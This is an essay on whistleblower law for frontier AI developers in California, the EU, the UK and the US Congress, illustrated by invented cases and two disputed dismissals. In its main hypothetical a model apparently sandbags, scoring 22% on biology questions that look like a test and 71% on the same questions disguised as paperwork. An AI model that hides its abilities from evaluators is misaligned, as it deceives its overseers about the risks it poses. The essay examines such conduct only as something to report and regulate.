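The letter's signatories also complained that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

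The United States has no general federal law protecting whistleblowers in private companies. Congress has legislated industry by industry, so a railway worker who reports hazardous conditions has federal protection, but a developer who reports a hazardous model generally does not. Federal employees are protected when they report a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, even if nobody has broken a rule.

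The law often takes years to catch up with a new technology. Bullock and Arnold give the example of the file-sharing service Napster, which began in 1999. Courts were still working out in 2005 which such services were legal. They also imagine an AI company whose tests show that its new model can carry out devastating cyberattacks. The company releases the model with safeguards that its own staff think are easy to get around, and publicly misdescribes the test results. A prosecutor might find a crime in this after a disaster, but an employee who wanted to warn the government beforehand could not be sure that the company had committed one.

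Opacity makes this harder still, because a developer who cannot explain a strange result can hardly say which rule somebody broke.

### California's SB 53 and section 1102.5

California addressed part of this problem in September 2025. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, protects some employees who report a serious danger, even if the danger breaks no law. It supplements section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code, an older rule that covers every industry.

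| | SB 53's rule on dangers | Section 1102.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Employees of a frontier developer who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Any employee |
| What they may report | A specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a "catastrophic risk" | A breach of any federal, state or local law or regulation |
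| How sure they must be | Reasonable cause to believe it | Reasonable cause to believe it |
| Whom they may tell | The state Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager above them, or a colleague covered by SB 53 who can investigate or correct the problem | A government or law enforcement agency, a manager above them, a colleague who can investigate or correct the problem, or a public inquiry |

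This law defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. As of January 2026, only OpenAI and xAI were publicly known to have done so, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. A company that trained an equally dangerous model with fewer operations could fall outside the law.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. A developer who expects a model to help a human criminal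 carry out a huge cyberattack is therefore not clearly covered.

Companies with annual revenue above $500 million must also run an anonymous internal channel for these employees. They must update the person who made the report every month on the investigation, and share reports and responses every quarter with officers and directors, except those accused in the report. These deadlines fill a gap in OpenAI's published policy, which sets none for safety concerns.

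The Institute for Law & AI points out that an employee may use the channel in good faith, but is protected from retaliation only if they have reasonable cause to believe what they report. Someone with a sincere but poorly supported worry could therefore use the channel as intended, lose their anonymity and have no claim under SB 53 if the company punished them.

An employee who sues over retaliation must first show that the report more likely than not contributed to the dismissal or other harm. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway for legitimate reasons. A judge can block the retaliation while the case continues, and must consider whether the retaliation would frighten other employees. An employee who wins can recover legal fees.

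The fines for retaliation are small. California's labour commissioner can fine a company up to $10,000 for each act of retaliation, while other breaches of SB 53 can cost up to $1 million. A large AI developer would worry more about damages in a lawsuit.

SB 53 probably protects more people through section 1102.5 than through its own rule on reporting dangers. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, and no frontier developer may make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Breaking these rules is now illegal, so section 1102.5 protects any employee who reports it, including an engineer who does not work on safety.

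### How the bill became narrower

A California Legislature analysis describes an earlier version of SB 53 as protecting employees in general, not only those responsible for certain risks. By September 2025, legislators had also removed protection for contractors, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). They had dropped independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, two changes the committee attributes to opponents' concerns.

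*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticised the late changes. When the San Francisco Public Press asked the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, why legislators had made them, he said he could not recall the details. His office declined to name those involved. Letters in the legislature's files show that opponents had objected strongly to the early whistleblower rules, but they do not show who persuaded whom to change them.

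Removing contractors is particularly hard to defend, because AI companies often hire them to attack models and look for weaknesses. There is a better reason for limiting the rule on dangers to risk staff, who are more likely to know whether a result is alarming. But the wording is too vague to tell whether an engineer who protects the model's weights qualifies, and people who are unsure of their protection tend to keep quiet.

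Other changes broadened the protection. An early draft required a risk to more than 100 people, while the final law requires a risk to more than 50. Without SB 53, a safety researcher in California who reported a legal but deadly risk would have had no clear statutory protection. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written by experts whom the state's governor had convened, describes whistleblower protection as one of the main ways to make the industry more transparent. It also costs companies little, since they mainly have to refrain from punishing people.

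### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects people who report breaches of EU law in certain fields, and the AI Act extends this protection to people who report breaches of the Act. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) gives August 2026 as the planned start of this extension for employees whose contracts are under EU law.

To be protected, a whistleblower needs reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true and concerns a breach that has happened or is very likely to happen. The whistleblower can go straight to an authority without telling the company first. For the most capable models, that authority is the European AI Office, which opened an online tool for anonymous reports in November 2025. Whistleblowers are also protected if they go public when the authorities fail to act in time or the danger is imminent.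 Once they show that they made a report and then suffered harm, the employer has to prove that the harm had another cause. This is easier for the employee than California's rule, which requires the employee to first show a link between the report and the harm.

The Directive's protection still depends on a breach of the law. Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice go further and promise not to retaliate against people who report systemic risks to the authorities and reasonably believe what they report. An employee may find this promise harder to enforce in court than the Directive's protection.

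Since 1999, Britain has protected workers who report dangers even when nobody has broken the law. Under the Employment Rights Act 1996, as amended, a worker must reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show one of several problems, such as a likely danger to somebody's health or safety. The Act sets no minimum number of victims.

Workers can tell their employer or a lawyer fairly easily. To tell a regulator on an official list, they must also reasonably believe that the information is substantially true and within that regulator's remit. To go to the press, they must normally have already told their employer or a regulator, or have good reason to fear retaliation or a cover-up, and the disclosure must be reasonable in the circumstances.

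### The federal bill in the United States

Three Republican and three Democratic senators introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the U.S. Senate in May 2025. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report a violation of federal law, a security lapse that could let someone steal advanced AI technology, or a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger. They could report to a manager, a regulator, the Attorney General or Congress. Whistleblowers who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back, with double back pay and damages, and no contract could take away these rights.

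The bill sets no minimum death toll, so it is much broader than SB 53. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Chuck Grassley's office, lists the National Whistleblower Center among 22 groups that backed the bill in a letter to the responsible committee. Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical rules as an amendment to the annual defence bill in June 2026, and Grassley tried to pass the original bill by unanimous consent in late September. The original bill was still pending on 5 November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), so developers cannot rely on it.

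Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but propose amendments, including these:

- **Delete "failure to appropriately respond".** A company could point to almost any response, however superficial, and argue that the whistleblower had no protection.
- **Cover outside evaluators.** The bill protects only people whom the company pays.
- **Count shares as lost pay.** Self-reported figures suggest that 44 to 57% of an Anthropic engineer's pay is equity, and courts disagree about whether an employee can recover shares that have not yet vested.
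- **Protect visas.** An employee on a work visa may lose the right to stay in the country along with the job.
- **Presume retaliation for 90 days.** If a company punished someone within 90 days of a report, it would have to show that it had another reason.
- **Protect public disclosure in some cases**, such as when official routes have failed or the danger is serious and imminent.

The objection to "failure to appropriately respond" is sound but slightly overstated. Whistleblowers would need only a reasonable belief that the response was inadequate, not proof. The phrase would still discourage them from going to the government before the company had a chance to respond.

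Congress may also replace state rules on frontier developers' transparency with federal ones under the FRONTIER Act, which two members of the House introduced in July 2026. One of the bill's sponsors hoped for a vote in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Section 1102.5 also covers breaches of federal law, so Californians could still report companies that broke the new rules. People in other states might have less protection. In Utah, a bill that would have let AI whistleblowers sue died in the state senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026).

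### A developer who thinks a model is hiding what it can do

In an invented case, Tess tests models at a large frontier developer to find out whether they could help someone make a biological weapon. She gives a new model 300 questions about growing dangerous viruses. It gets 22% right when the questions look like an exam, but 71% when she hides the same questions in ordinary laboratory paperwork. She repeats the experiment with new questions and finds the same gap.

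Tess suspects that the model recognises tests and hides its ability, but she cannot explain how or why. Her manager thinks the paperwork simply contains useful hints. The company plans to release the model in nine days as safe for biology, and Tess knows of no law that anyone has broken.

| Where Tess works | Does her belief count? | Whom may she tell? | What protection does she get? |
|---|---|---|---|
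| California | Probably, if she can connect the results to a weapon that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people | Her managers, a colleague covered by SB 53 who can investigate, the Attorney General or a federal authority | The company must justify a dismissal with clear and convincing evidence once she shows that her report contributed to it; a judge can step in early |
| European Union | Probably, if she has grounds to think the company will breach its duty to assess the risk | The company's channel, the AI Office or a national authority; the public in limited cases | The company must prove that any harm to her had another cause |
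| United Kingdom | Yes, if she reasonably believes that people's lives are likely to be in danger | Her employer or a lawyer; a regulator with a suitable remit; others under stricter conditions | Compensation without an upper limit; a tribunal can keep her pay going if she applies within seven days of dismissal |
| United States, if the federal bill passes | Probably, if she reasonably believes the company is not responding properly to a specific danger | Her managers, a regulator, the Attorney General or Congress | Her job back, double back pay and damages |

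None of these laws requires Tess to explain the model. A reasonable belief can be wrong, so she would not lose protection just because the manager turned out to be right about the hints. But a court would want to know what she did to check. Her repeated experiment helps her much more than one odd transcript would, and her case would be stronger if she had also tested the manager's theory, for instance by removing anything from the paperwork that might give away an answer.

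In California, a developer has to be careful about whom she tells. SB 53's list of recipients for reports of a danger that breaks no law does not include journalists, outside assessors such as METR, or the state's Office of Emergency Services, even though that office collects reports of AI incidents.

Tess's position there could improve after the release. If the company publishes the 22% score as evidence that the model is safe, without mentioning the 71%, it may be making a misleading statement about catastrophic risk, which SB 53 forbids. The law excuses reasonable statements made in good faith, but this excuse is weaker if Tess had already told the company about the problem. She could then use section 1102.5 to report the suspected violation to any government agency.

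In the EU, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them and to assess and reduce systemic risks. If her manager refuses to look at her results before the release, she has good grounds to suspect a breach. If a team is seriously investigating the results, she probably has to wait or rely on the Code of Practice.

British law fits her concern best, but she would have no obvious body to report it to, because Britain has no general AI regulator. The Health and Safety Executive deals with dangers from workplaces, so a model's advice to the public may be outside its remit. The government's AI Security Institute would understand her results, but it is not a regulator, so a report to it would probably have to meet the stricter conditions. If the company dismissed her, she would also have to persuade a tribunal that her disclosure was the main reason, whereas in California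 it only has to be a contributing factor.

Tess can't choose the law that suits her best. In each country she should see a lawyer before sending anything, as Kodama and Chen advise.

### The same results in the hands of a contractor

Suppose Victor, a freelance virologist whom the company pays by the day, gets the same results. His belief is as reasonable as hers, but in some places he has far less protection.

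**California.** SB 53 and section 1102.5 cover only employees, so the company could decline to renew his contract. He might still persuade a court that he was really an employee. State law generally treats workers as employees unless the company shows that they are free from its control, do work outside its usual business and run an independent trade. He would have a good argument if he had tested the company's models full-time for a year, but not if he had come in for a week between other clients.

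**European Union.** The Directive covers self-employed people as well as staff of contractors and suppliers, so Victor has much the same protection as Tess.

UK law protects agency workers and many contractors who do the work personally, but not someone who genuinely runs their own business and has the AI company as a customer.

**The federal bill.** Victor would have protection as an independent contractor, even after his contract ended.

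If Victor worked instead for an outside evaluator such as METR, which takes no payment from the companies it studies, the federal bill might not help him. Gitau and colleagues point out that researchers in this position are neither employees nor contractors of the AI company, so it could end their access without breaking the bill's rule on retaliation. Their proposed amendment would fix this serious gap by covering anyone a company has given access to an unreleased system under a written agreement.

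### Two disputed dismissals

In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive who had opposed a planned "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT produce sexual content. She had also raised concerns about child safety. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to these objections, and that she had discriminated against a male employee on the basis of sex. She denies this. Sayidali and colleagues, who campaign for stronger protection, stress that the dismissal came within weeks of her objections, but admit that almost nobody can prove it was retaliation.

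In June a former engineer at xAI sued the company in a California state court, claiming that it fired him after he repeatedly raised concerns about its chatbot Grok, including about safety and discriminatory bias (Berg, 2026, Law360). So far, mainly his account is public. xAI can dispute that he raised these concerns or that they influenced his dismissal, and it can try to prove that it would have dismissed him anyway.

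Outsiders should not assume that either company retaliated. But a company can have a real complaint about an employee and act on it only because the employee has become a nuisance. To tell an honest dismissal from a pretext, a court needs to know who made the decision, what they knew, and how the company treated others accused of the same thing, and nearly all of this evidence is in the company's files.

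The timing of a dismissal is useful evidence of retaliation, but it can mislead. Suppose a company dismisses 5% of its staff a year for ordinary reasons, and 100 employees raise concerns. It will dismiss about one of them within 90 days for those ordinary reasons. If it also dismisses two others for raising concerns, a rule that presumes retaliation in any dismissal within 90 days will be right about two cases and wrong about one. The presumption seems worth having because employees can't see the company's files, but the company needs a real chance to rebut it.

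Even proof of the motive might not be enough. Objecting to sexual content does not count as reporting a catastrophic risk under SB 53, so the OpenAI executive would probably have needed to show she had reason to think the launch would break a law, such as one protecting children. The engineer's concern about bias might be protected if he reasonably believed that Grok's answers led to illegal discrimination, but a general warning that a chatbot was unsafe might not be.

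Employees can make retaliation easier to prove by putting a warning in writing, with the date, the danger they foresee and any law they think applies. Taking confidential documents home can give the company a legitimate reason to dismiss an employee.

### What a whistleblower should keep confidential

Companies have good reasons to want limits on disclosure. If the law protected every disclosure about a frontier model, a company could hire a rival's engineer to learn the rival's secrets. Publishing details of a dangerous ability could also help criminals or hostile governments reproduce it. Tess's test questions, for example, might help someone grow a virus.

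American trade secret law already lets whistleblowers give secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of the law. This exception does not clearly cover Tess while the danger she reports breaks no law, so she should tell the Attorney General no more about the model's design than her warning requires. Congress could easily extend the exception to reports of serious dangers.

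Developers of opaque systems will also raise many false alarms. If every one reached the press, the public would soon stop listening, and companies might stop letting staff run the tests that produce strange results. A mistaken report to a competent authority does much less harm, because officials spend some time on it, perhaps ask the company a few questions, and close the file.

These arguments strongly support limiting whom a developer may tell and how much detail they may give, but they are much weaker grounds for protecting only reports of crimes or of dangers to more than 50 people. An official can read a confidential warning about a risk to 20 people without endangering any trade secrets.

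Confidential reporting is only worthwhile if the recipient can act on it, and California has not ensured this. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken the law, and that the Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour. Both also need experts who could understand results like Tess's. From January 2027 the Attorney General must publish an anonymised annual report on employees' warnings, which should at least show whether anyone is using the system.

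If the authorities can't or won't act, the case for going public becomes much stronger. European and British law already allow this in some circumstances, and American law should too. Tess could then say publicly, without revealing any test questions, that her employer had released a model that scored 22% when it seemed to recognise a test and 71% when it did not, and that nobody had investigated the difference.
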